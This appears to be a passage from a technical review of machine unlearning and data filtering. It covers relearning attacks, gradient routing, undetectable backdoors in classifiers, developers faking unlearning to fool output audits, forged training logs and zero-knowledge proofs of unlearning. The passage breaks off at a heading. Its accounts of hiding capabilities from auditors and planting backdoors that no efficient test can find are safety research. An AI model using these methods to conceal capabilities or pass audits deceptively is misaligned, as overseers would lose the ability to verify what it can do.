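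A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Resistance to 305 million tokens of training is a low financial barrier for an attacker who already has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. This doesn't mean that filtering failed to remove the capability, because teaching a small model a narrow subject is cheap even if the model has never seen it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to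 be harder to obtain than the computing time, since dangerous material takes more expertise to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitute.

### Filtering single words, and larger models

Hazardous passages often appear inside harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes filtering individual tokens. The method replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder that the model isn't trained to predict. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to keep the model from learning it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

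The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

Two later studies also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested language models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can also learn from the permitted text, while large models gain more from the specialist text.

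Maiwald and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences instead of language. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins. The cost of full recovery rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

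Filtering requires labeling the whole training corpus. Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, may avoid this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether matching a filtered model's outputs is enough to remove a capability.

Researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. Judged by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

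Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the most successful attack at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialized network relearned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The two imitators gave nearly the same answers before the attack, so a test of outputs could not have distinguished suppression from removal.

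A developer rarely has a filtered model for a new network to match, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned one instead. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trained a new network to match its output probabilities on unlabelled text. This always slowed relearning, in some cases to nearly the rate of a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should no longer solve, and the network trained to match it resisted relearning less well than one trained to match a better-unlearned model.

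Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

When α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues call the method UNDO, and score its resistance to relearning as

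(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the forget task after the attack. A score of 0 means that the model resists no better than one that has only been through ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that it resists as well as a filtered model. This is close to the scale from suppression to removal. More damage raised the score but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model for 60–80% of the cost of retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

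The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, by shrinking every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. The model then relearned WMDP material more slowly, but its general exam score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The distillation used to repair the model used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus, so longer distillation might do better. This experiment compared UNDO only with other unlearning methods, so it doesn't show how far the model was from true removal.

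Distillation probably works because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs and never receives its weights. If a network spreads each capability over weights that also serve many others, the compute needed to remove one may depend on how much of the network has to be rebuilt. Lasting removal with little compute might then be impossible for a conventionally trained model. Damaging the weights would be necessary but not sufficient, so the repaired model would still need a relearning test. The extra compute matters less to developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, since they could unlearn the hazardous material before distilling.

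### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

A developer can also train on hazardous text but control which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of the network.
2. Train on everything, but let the text to be forgotten update mainly the extra neurons in those layers.
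3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

Routing has an advantage over using the same labels to filter the data, because related material tends to collect in the same place even without a label. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

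In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. They switched the reserved weights off for some other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All remaining text updated the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

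They then fine-tuned this model and several others on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Biology tokens needed | Share of the strict filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then edited with RMU | 13 million | 14% |
| Trained without biology | 85 million | 92% |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science | 92 million | 100% |
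| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 100% |

The table compares relearning with first learning, as the standard requires. After RMU, relearning took only about a seventh as much training as first learning, while deleting the reserved weights left the model no easier to teach than a strictly filtered one. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance matched the masked model's. In the later stages of the attack, the masked model resisted about as well as the filtered model trained without biology.

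Masking helps most when labels are missing. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

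Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives a network a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An 800-million-parameter model with one module removed performed much like a model trained on data with that subject filtered out, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of a conventional unlearning method.

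Roland and colleagues compare models by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance on the removed subjects. When they labelled only half of the data, this fraction was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. However, half a million tokens is a small extraction budget, and they expect a larger one to bring back some of the capability even in filtered models.

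*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses larger models, with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. It adds removable parts to a pretrained model and keeps the original weights fixed, so the method can remove only what the model learned after pretraining.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into parts that can be removed. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The method trains a removable set of experts on hazardous text, and trains the others on general text while the removable ones are off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is supposed to fade. But the model's attention layers and other shared weights stay fixed, so any hazardous knowledge in them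 would remain. Relearning tests that compare the model with one trained on filtered data would show how much this matters.

### More resistance than a filtered model

A model can also be harder to teach than one that never saw the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data and then used some of it for gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical papers each needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest models, the results were:

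| Training | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of gradient ascent over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach medicine, so much of the filtered model's improvement probably came from adapting to the style of research papers.

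It is also unclear whether the twentyfold figure reflects removal. Gradient ascent may have erased medical knowledge that the filtered model picked up from permitted text, or it may have made the model harder to train on medicine. On medical exam questions, the model trained with gradient ascent scored below the document-filtered model throughout a longer attack, but it matched the token-filtered model by the end. Fine-tuning all the models on unrelated text before the attack could help distinguish the two explanations, because it might remove an obstacle to training.

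### Obtaining a reference model

The most direct way to get a reference model for a new method is to train two models with the same design and amount of training, one on all the data and one on filtered data. This takes little compute with small networks, which is why much of this evidence comes from languages, arithmetic and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare how fast the edited model and the filtered model relearn. They tested circuit breaking this way on WMDP biology, making a comparison that most tests of edited models omit.

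The filter applied to the reference model's training data affects how the unlearned model is judged. If the filter misses hazardous text, the reference model will already have learned some of the target and will relearn it quickly, which makes the unlearned model look better than it is. If the filter removes neighbouring subjects as well as the target, the reference model will learn slowly and make the unlearned model look worse. Shilov and colleagues found only a small difference between their two filters, at 85 million tokens against 92 million, but they were removing biology from an encyclopedia with a topic label on every article. An auditor working with general web text, which lacks such labels, could report results for both a narrow and a broad filter.

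Outsiders can rarely build a matching reference for a commercial model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computation they spent on it. An auditor would also need the rest of the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

### What gets past a filter

According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier built for *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If 1% of a corpus of 100 million documents were hazardous, the classifier would reject about 1.2 million harmless documents and miss 20,000 hazardous ones, nearly as many as the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Larger models may learn more from each hazardous document the classifier misses. Rathi and Radford found that a poor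 classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to reject more text and spends more on pretraining.

Even a perfect filter cannot stop a model from inferring things from permitted text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the few French phrases quoted in some of its English training documents. Filtering single tokens would remove such phrases but would not stop a model from combining harmless facts.

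Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained clearly ahead. In another test, removing some families of viruses had little effect on predictions for the others, so learning about one family did little to improve predictions for another.

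The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge of biological threats depends on precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model can produce toxic language without any such facts.

### Scale and cost

The largest models in these pretraining experiments are still small. Beam, the Reflection AI model, has over 70 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models and was trained on over 40 times as much text. Filtering has more effect on larger models, at least up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. They also did not test whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

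Selective gradient masking slowed training on general material by 5–6%, and filtering adds even less overhead. The main drawback is that a developer must choose the target capability before pretraining or pretrain again. A company that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would need two filtered models, which Anthropic describes as prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. GRAM provided five versions for the cost of training one, but only for subjects chosen in advance. If a hazard is discovered after training, the developer has to retrain, distil an unlearned model, or rely on an edit that may only suppress the capability.

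## Why failed extraction does not prove absence

A model that passes a test for a capability has that capability, but a model can also withstand prompts, probes and fine-tuning and still contain what testers were looking for. How much a failed attack proves depends on who built the model. Someone who wants to hide a capability can use cryptography to prevent efficient tests from finding it. An honest developer has no secret key and no reason to hide anything, so failed attacks on that developer's model are better evidence that the capability is absent.

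No one could recover the encrypted "1948" because the developer had destroyed the private key. A developer who kept the key could decrypt the answer at any time, while outsiders' extractors would still fail.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on applications the bank held back for testing. But the company has added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control the decision. The key holder can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

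"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be a classifier from the ordinary training procedure and h̃ one from the dishonest procedure, which also outputs the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that examines a classifier and answers 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. A test that approves 99% of honestly trained classifiers must therefore approve about 99% of backdoored ones. An unlimited search might still find the backdoor, since the definition covers only tests that run in polynomial time.

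Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two versions of the result, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's access | Sends inputs and reads the answers | Also reads every weight and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers; a second construction assumes a different hard problem |
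| What outsiders learn from altered inputs | Nothing that helps them make new ones | Enough to alter any other input |
| Effect of further training | The backdoor usually survives | An open question |

Random testing has no realistic chance of finding the backdoor. In a simplified form of the black-box version, any given input triggers it with probability 2^(−n), where the attacker chooses n. If n is 128, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second for a century has about one chance in 10^20 of triggering it.

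In the white-box version, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even a proof that the company followed the procedure would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered those numbers.

The result also rules out certifying that a classifier is robust. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. A backdoored version of such a classifier could be fooled on every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

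The black-box argument extends naturally to language models that have unlearned something, though neither theorem is about them. Suppose a model answers dangerous biology questions only when the prompt contains a code that its developer alone can generate. A tester limited to chat could not efficiently distinguish it from a model that lacks the capability but behaves the same way when the code is absent. A tester with the weights might find the part of the network that checks the code and bypass it, because the black-box version does not disguise that part. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable in the weights and impossible for outsiders to copy.

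The white-box theorem covers networks far simpler than a language model, so it doesn't prove that anyone could hide biology knowledge in a language model this way. But if the lattice assumption is true, no efficient test can certify that neural networks in general are free of hidden behaviour, because such a test would have to work on these simple networks too.

### A secret that a program uses but nobody can extract

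*On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2016) shows that being able to read the prover's code may not be enough for an extractor to avoid this problem. A one-way function is extractable if, for every efficient program that outputs one of its values, an efficient extractor can find an input that produces that value. This means that nobody can produce a value without knowing an input behind it. The program and the extractor receive the same extra information, which may be chosen after the extractor is fixed. An auditor who chooses extraction methods before the developer hands over the model is in a similar position.

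The extra information can itself be a program, and its author may have obfuscated it, rewriting the code so that it still works but is hard to understand. Bitansky and colleagues use a form called indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that always produce the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

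1. The first program takes the function's public key, derives a secret input from it, and prints only the function's value at that input.
2. Suppose an extractor could read the obfuscated program and find an input that produces this value.
3. A second program produces the same outputs, but it simply stores the value for this one key and can no longer compute the secret input behind it.
4. The extractor cannot tell the two obfuscated programs apart, so it must succeed on the second as well.
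5. The second program reveals nothing useful beyond the value, so the extractor must have reversed the one-way function, which is infeasible by definition.

If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, then no one-way function is extractable when the extra information can be of any polynomial length. Bitansky and colleagues say the secret is "actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation". The obfuscated program uses the secret whenever it runs, but no efficient algorithm can extract it from the program's code.

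They built this program specifically to defeat extractors, and they describe it as contrived. The theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything similar. They also construct functions that have working extractors when the extra information has a fixed maximum length. But each output must be longer than the extra information, so if that information were a model with billions of weights, each output would be billions of digits long. These functions are also designed to allow extraction, and a model's knowledge of biology is not.

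The theorem still allows each program to have its own extractor, with an unobfuscated copy of the program built in. Such an extractor could exist without any auditor being able to find it. The (B, δ) definition of removal covers every extractor within budget B, including those that nobody outside the developer could construct. An extractor that contains the developer's key may take little compute to run, and a key of a few hundred digits is far too short to hold a large body of hazardous knowledge. By that definition, the capability is still in the model, even if every attack testers can devise fails.

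### Developers with nothing to hide

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a capability is gone when the attack usually succeeds on models that have it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an unlearned model still has a capability. Suppose also that the attack succeeds on 90% of models that have the capability and appears to succeed on 5% of models that don't. If the attack fails, the probability that the capability remains drops to about 10%. But if any remaining capability would be hidden behind an undetectable backdoor, the attack appears to succeed 5% of the time whether or not the capability is there, so a failure leaves the probability at 50%.

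The 90% in this example can come only from testing the attack on models known to contain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger made one such model by hiding invented birthdays in its early layers. Retraining then raised its accuracy about nine-tenths of the way from the level of a model that had never learned the birthdays to its own level before they were hidden.

Deeb and Roger designed this model as a difficult case, meant to hide each person's birthday separately. They also trained it to keep other invented birthdays of the same kind, so that training penalised it for withholding them all. Even after an extensive search for good settings, it was only 72% accurate on the birthdays it was supposed to keep. Ordinary training seems to be poor at hiding facts this selectively, which makes accidental concealment less of a worry.

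This shows the attack can find hidden knowledge, but a result from one model doesn't establish how often it does. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result transfers to more natural cases. They also ran the attack on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. That is useful evidence because Li and colleagues had not edited the model to hide anything.

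Failed attacks are stronger evidence that knowledge is absent if the developer did not train the model against them. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and the method by Yan and colleagues trains a model until a probe labels its activations harmless. Even if the developer intends to remove the knowledge, either method could produce a model that keeps it and still passes the tests used in training. According to Deeb and Roger, TAR's own paper shows that TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

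### Passing an audit without unlearning

A dishonest developer doesn't need cryptography to fool an auditor who looks only at outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* tested two simple deceptions on image classifiers. The developer faked forgetting a whole class of pictures by retraining only the final layer to give uncertain predictions for that class. For requests to forget individual pictures, the developer left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those pictures and returned predictions typical of unseen pictures from the same class.

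On average, three output checks accepted 97.0% of these deceptions as successful unlearning for whole classes and 97.7% for individual pictures. One check measured accuracy, another used membership inference, and the third compared predictions before and after the supposed unlearning. A verifier that examines gradients rejected 79.6% of the deceptions for individual pictures but only 15.7% of those for whole classes.

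A cleverer output check would not solve the problem. Suppose that, for any query, the deceptive service's response differs from a truly unlearned model's with probability at most ε when the two are matched as closely as possible. After T queries, the difference between an auditor's acceptance rates for the two is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 queries, this is about 9.5 percentage points, whatever statistic the auditor calculates.

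The paper therefore proposes an audit of the model's activations. The auditor runs the original and submitted models on the forget set and on similar retained pictures, and measures four kinds of change:

- which units are most active
- how far the activations have changed direction
- which other pictures have the most similar activations
- how closely each picture still resembles others of its class

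The audit passes the model if at least two of these changes are clearly larger for the forget set than for the retained pictures. To decide what counts as clearly larger, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" and measures how large a difference arises by chance.

This audit accepted 98.9% of real unlearning runs for whole classes and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptions. It also rejected most models that had received extra training on the forget set with correct labels. Such training changes the activations but strengthens the knowledge. Without the comparison with retained pictures, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual pictures.

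However, a "real" run in these tests means that the developer applied a recognised unlearning method, which could be approximate. The audit looks for a change specific to the forget set, which does not show that the knowledge is gone. RMU greatly changes activations on hazardous text but leaves the knowledge recoverable, so a model edited with RMU would probably pass a similar audit. The audit also accepted 84.2% of the models for whole classes and 64.7% for individual pictures when the developer had unlearned only 75% of the requested pictures.

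*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* argues that faking the activations would take more work than honest unlearning. The developer would first have to unlearn the data to see what the activations should look like, then train a second model to match them while keeping the knowledge. This assumes that the developer needs a properly unlearned model to copy, but an RMU-style disturbance might pass verification without one. A developer who values the hidden capability might also accept the extra work.

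### Destroying a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show why further training often fails to destroy the black-box version of an undetectable backdoor. Ordinary training examples never trigger the hidden mechanism, so in most natural designs they produce no gradient that would change it.

They also prove that anyone can convert a neural network classifier into one that behaves identically but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the answer stays the same and every gradient is zero. A tester would notice that training had no effect and could reject the model, but the backdoor would remain. Whether the white-box version can survive training is an open question, so the theorems don't show that a backdoor can both survive training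 and be undetectable in the weights.

Distillation is more promising. The new network is trained on the old one's outputs for ordinary inputs, which never trigger the backdoor, so it has no examples of the hidden behaviour to copy. This is an inference from how distillation works and has not been tested here. Distillation could fail if the suspect developer supplies the new network's starting weights, because control over random numbers is enough to plant the white-box backdoor, so an independent party would have to do it. The original weights would remain as dangerous as before.

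*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that some defences can remove backdoors without detecting them. One of its examples is a program that adds numbers but has been rigged to get some sums wrong, such as 30 + 40. To find 30 + 40, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 30 + 17 and 40 − 17. The program returns 47 and 23. The user then asks for 47 + 23 and gets the correct answer, 70, without ever asking the rigged question.

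If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct answer at least about 99% of the time.

This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. They also show that no such defence can work for every kind of data. Nobody knows a comparable way to turn a question about a particular virus into random questions whose answers combine into the correct answer.

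Another defence averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can neutralise backdoors that rely on small changes, but an attacker who knows how much the defence alters the inputs can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the answers to every input near a chosen target, so the average will be wrong too.

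Most of these defences also address a different threat, in which a user wants correct answers from a model that someone else has rigged. When a developer releases an unlearned model, the user may be the attacker, who can run the weights without the averaging or random questions. One of the methods by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues produces a clean replacement model that a developer could release instead, but its guarantee covers only a class of simple functions.

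### A capability that others cannot trigger

A hidden capability might not matter if nobody can use it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. That standard is reasonable if the developer has destroyed the only key, as with the encrypted "1948", but it is less reassuring when an ordinary edit hides knowledge by accident. No key protects that knowledge, so someone may find an easy way to recover it once the weights are public.

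A developer who deliberately hides a capability has probably kept the key. In the bank example, the company planned to sell the use of its backdoor. The key could also be leaked by an employee or stolen. With the white-box version, anyone who compares one altered input with its original can work out the key and use it on every other input. The black-box version doesn't reveal its key this way, but whoever has the key can keep using it on any copy of the weights. If regulators are worried about the developer itself, it makes no difference that outsiders cannot trigger the capability.

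## Zero-knowledge proofs that an unlearning procedure was run

An auditor who doubts that a developer ran the promised unlearning can ask for a cryptographic proof. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights. A commitment is a short string, often a hash, that hides the contents but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then runs an agreed unlearning method and proves that it turned the old committed weights into the new ones. The proof is zero-knowledge, so the auditor can check it without learning the data or the weights. Its security rests on an extractor that recovers data and weights from the developer, not a capability from the model.

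### Forging a training history

Comparing weights cannot show whether a developer deleted a record, because different data can produce the same weights. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the changes that the records in a small batch would each make. If two records would change a weight by +0.4 and −0.2, the step changes it by +0.1. Two other records that would change it by +0.3 and −0.1 produce the same change.

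A developer might offer a log of its retraining as evidence, listing every batch and the weights after every step. The auditor recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small tolerance of the recorded one. A dishonest developer can take the log of the original training run and replace the batches that contain the deleted record with others that lead to nearly the same weights. The log now describes training without the record, but the model hasn't changed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

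Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning "is only well-defined at the algorithmic level", so a developer's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular procedure. They suggest verifying that claim with cryptography.

Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors left by existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a step, so a strict auditor would notice them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that records able to stand in for a given one are extremely rare. Under certain conditions, the volume they occupy shrinks at least as fast as

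ε^((d − r)/2),

where ε is the allowed error, d is the number of features in a record, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is one part in 100 million. A forger would therefore need highly unusual records, which Dixit and colleagues expect statistical tests to catch.

Their probability bounds assume that data are spread out rather than concentrated on particular points. Web text contains many copied passages, and an exact copy of a deleted document is a perfect substitute for it.

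Forging undermines claims about records more than claims about capabilities. Two training histories that end in the same weights produce the same capabilities, so an extraction test gives the same result whichever history is true.

### A protocol for deletion requests

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol in which a company proves to its users that it has honoured their deletion requests. They assume that the company may cheat. A single proof of deletion would not be enough, because the company could train on the record again the next day, so the protocol covers the model's whole history. The two sides first agree on functions for initialising, training and unlearning. The protocol then works as follows:

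1. The company commits to a starting model and an empty dataset, and proves that it initialised the model correctly.
2. Users send records to add or ask the company to delete records they sent earlier.
3. After adding records, the company publishes new commitments. It proves that the agreed training function produced the new model and that the training set contains no deleted record.
4. After a deletion, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning function and moved the record's hash from the training list to a list of deletions, which can only grow.
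5. It sends each user who requested a deletion a short proof that the record is on the deletion list. The two lists have no entries in common, so the record is not in the training set.

In the security game that defines cheating, a dishonest company wins if all its proofs pass but a record it deleted in one round is back in its dataset in a later round. The company never reveals the datasets, so the definition relies on a white-box extractor to output the datasets behind its commitments. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient company, there is an efficient extractor with which the company's chance of winning is negligible. Eisenhofer and colleagues exclude extra inputs that contain arbitrary obfuscated programs, which can defeat such an extractor.

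They tested the protocol on a server with 256 GB of memory. Proving that a linear regression model had trained on 100 records with ten features each took about four and a half minutes. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, it took 24 minutes. They then deleted ten records from the linear model in three ways:

- **Retraining without the records:** 4 minutes 58 seconds to prove.
- **Subtracting the weight changes that the records had caused:** 2 minutes 18 seconds.
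- **Training the model to do worse on the records:** 53 seconds.

The last method, a form of gradient ascent, took the least computation to prove here, but gradient ascent often leaves knowledge in a language model that fine-tuning can recover. The protocol accepts all three methods as valid unlearning because it checks only that the company ran the agreed function.

### Hidden deletions and verifiable randomness

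*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the committed dataset fixed and adds a committed table of zeros and ones. Training multiplies each feature by its entry in the table. If a record is (5, 2, 7) and its entries are (1, 0, 1), the model trains on (5, 0, 7). A developer can delete a whole record or only part of one, such as a face in a photograph. The protocol combines each new table with the previous one so that a zero can never become a one again. Outsiders cannot see which items the developer deleted or how many, whereas the earlier protocol reveals the number of deleted records.

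zkUnlearner also addresses forging during retraining. A proof that the developer trained on permitted batches doesn't rule out batches chosen to imitate the deleted data. Wang and colleagues object that the earlier protocol has no defence against this. That protocol does fix the source of randomness among its public settings, so its exposure depends partly on who chooses those settings.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to choose the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces unpredictable numbers along with a proof that the developer computed them correctly. If one of 256 records is deleted and each batch holds ten, a developer who can choose freely has about 2.7 × 10^17 batches to search for a forgery. With verifiable randomness, the developer gets only 26 batches in each pass through the data. Wang and colleagues do not bound the probability that one of the 26 is a good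 forgery.

Random batches do not help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because honest retraining will use the copy. Wang and colleagues therefore add a proof that flags any record whose effect on the weights is too similar to the deleted record's. They leave open what to do with a flagged record, since it may belong to someone who wants it kept.

Proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours.

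### Proofs for a larger model

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, reverse the roles. A company distributes a model to phones, each phone adapts it to its owner's private data, and the company later needs every phone to unlearn certain material. The phone has to prove that it complied without revealing its adapted model. The method avoids training altogether:

1. The company estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and publishes a list of them.
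2. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve performance on the owner's data.
3. The phone proves that the listed weights are zero and that its adjustment solves the equations defining the best one.

Checking a solution to linear equations takes much less computation than proving each step of a training run. Maheri and colleagues tested unlearning on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million parameters, by zeroing 4% of the weights in certain layers. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% for a retrained model. They also tested unlearning on OPT-125M, a small language model, but their measurements of proof overhead are for the image model.

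| Scheme | Computation proved | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Retraining after deleting 10 of 100 records | Linear regression | 5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training on 100 records | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | One training step on 50 records | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 0.94 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
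| Maheri and colleagues | Zeroing and adjusting weights | ViT-B/16 | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Maheri and colleagues | One pass of gradient ascent (estimate) | ViT-B/16 | 4.9 million hours | 3.6 hours |
| Maheri and colleagues | Retraining (estimate) | ViT-B/16 | 25 million hours | 67,000 hours |

The two estimates extrapolate from measurements of small pieces of the computation, and they probably reflect the performance of general-purpose proof systems more than that of the best available ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that zkDL, a system designed for neural networks, can prove a full pass of training in under a minute for image networks with tens of millions of parameters. The networks and datasets differ, but the gap is too wide for the estimates to reliably indicate what is possible.

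Maheri and colleagues state that "semantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee". Their proof shows that the phone applied the prescribed change. They assess forgetting separately, through accuracy and membership inference tests that use only the model's outputs. The phone may also keep a copy of its old weights.

### True certificates for bad models

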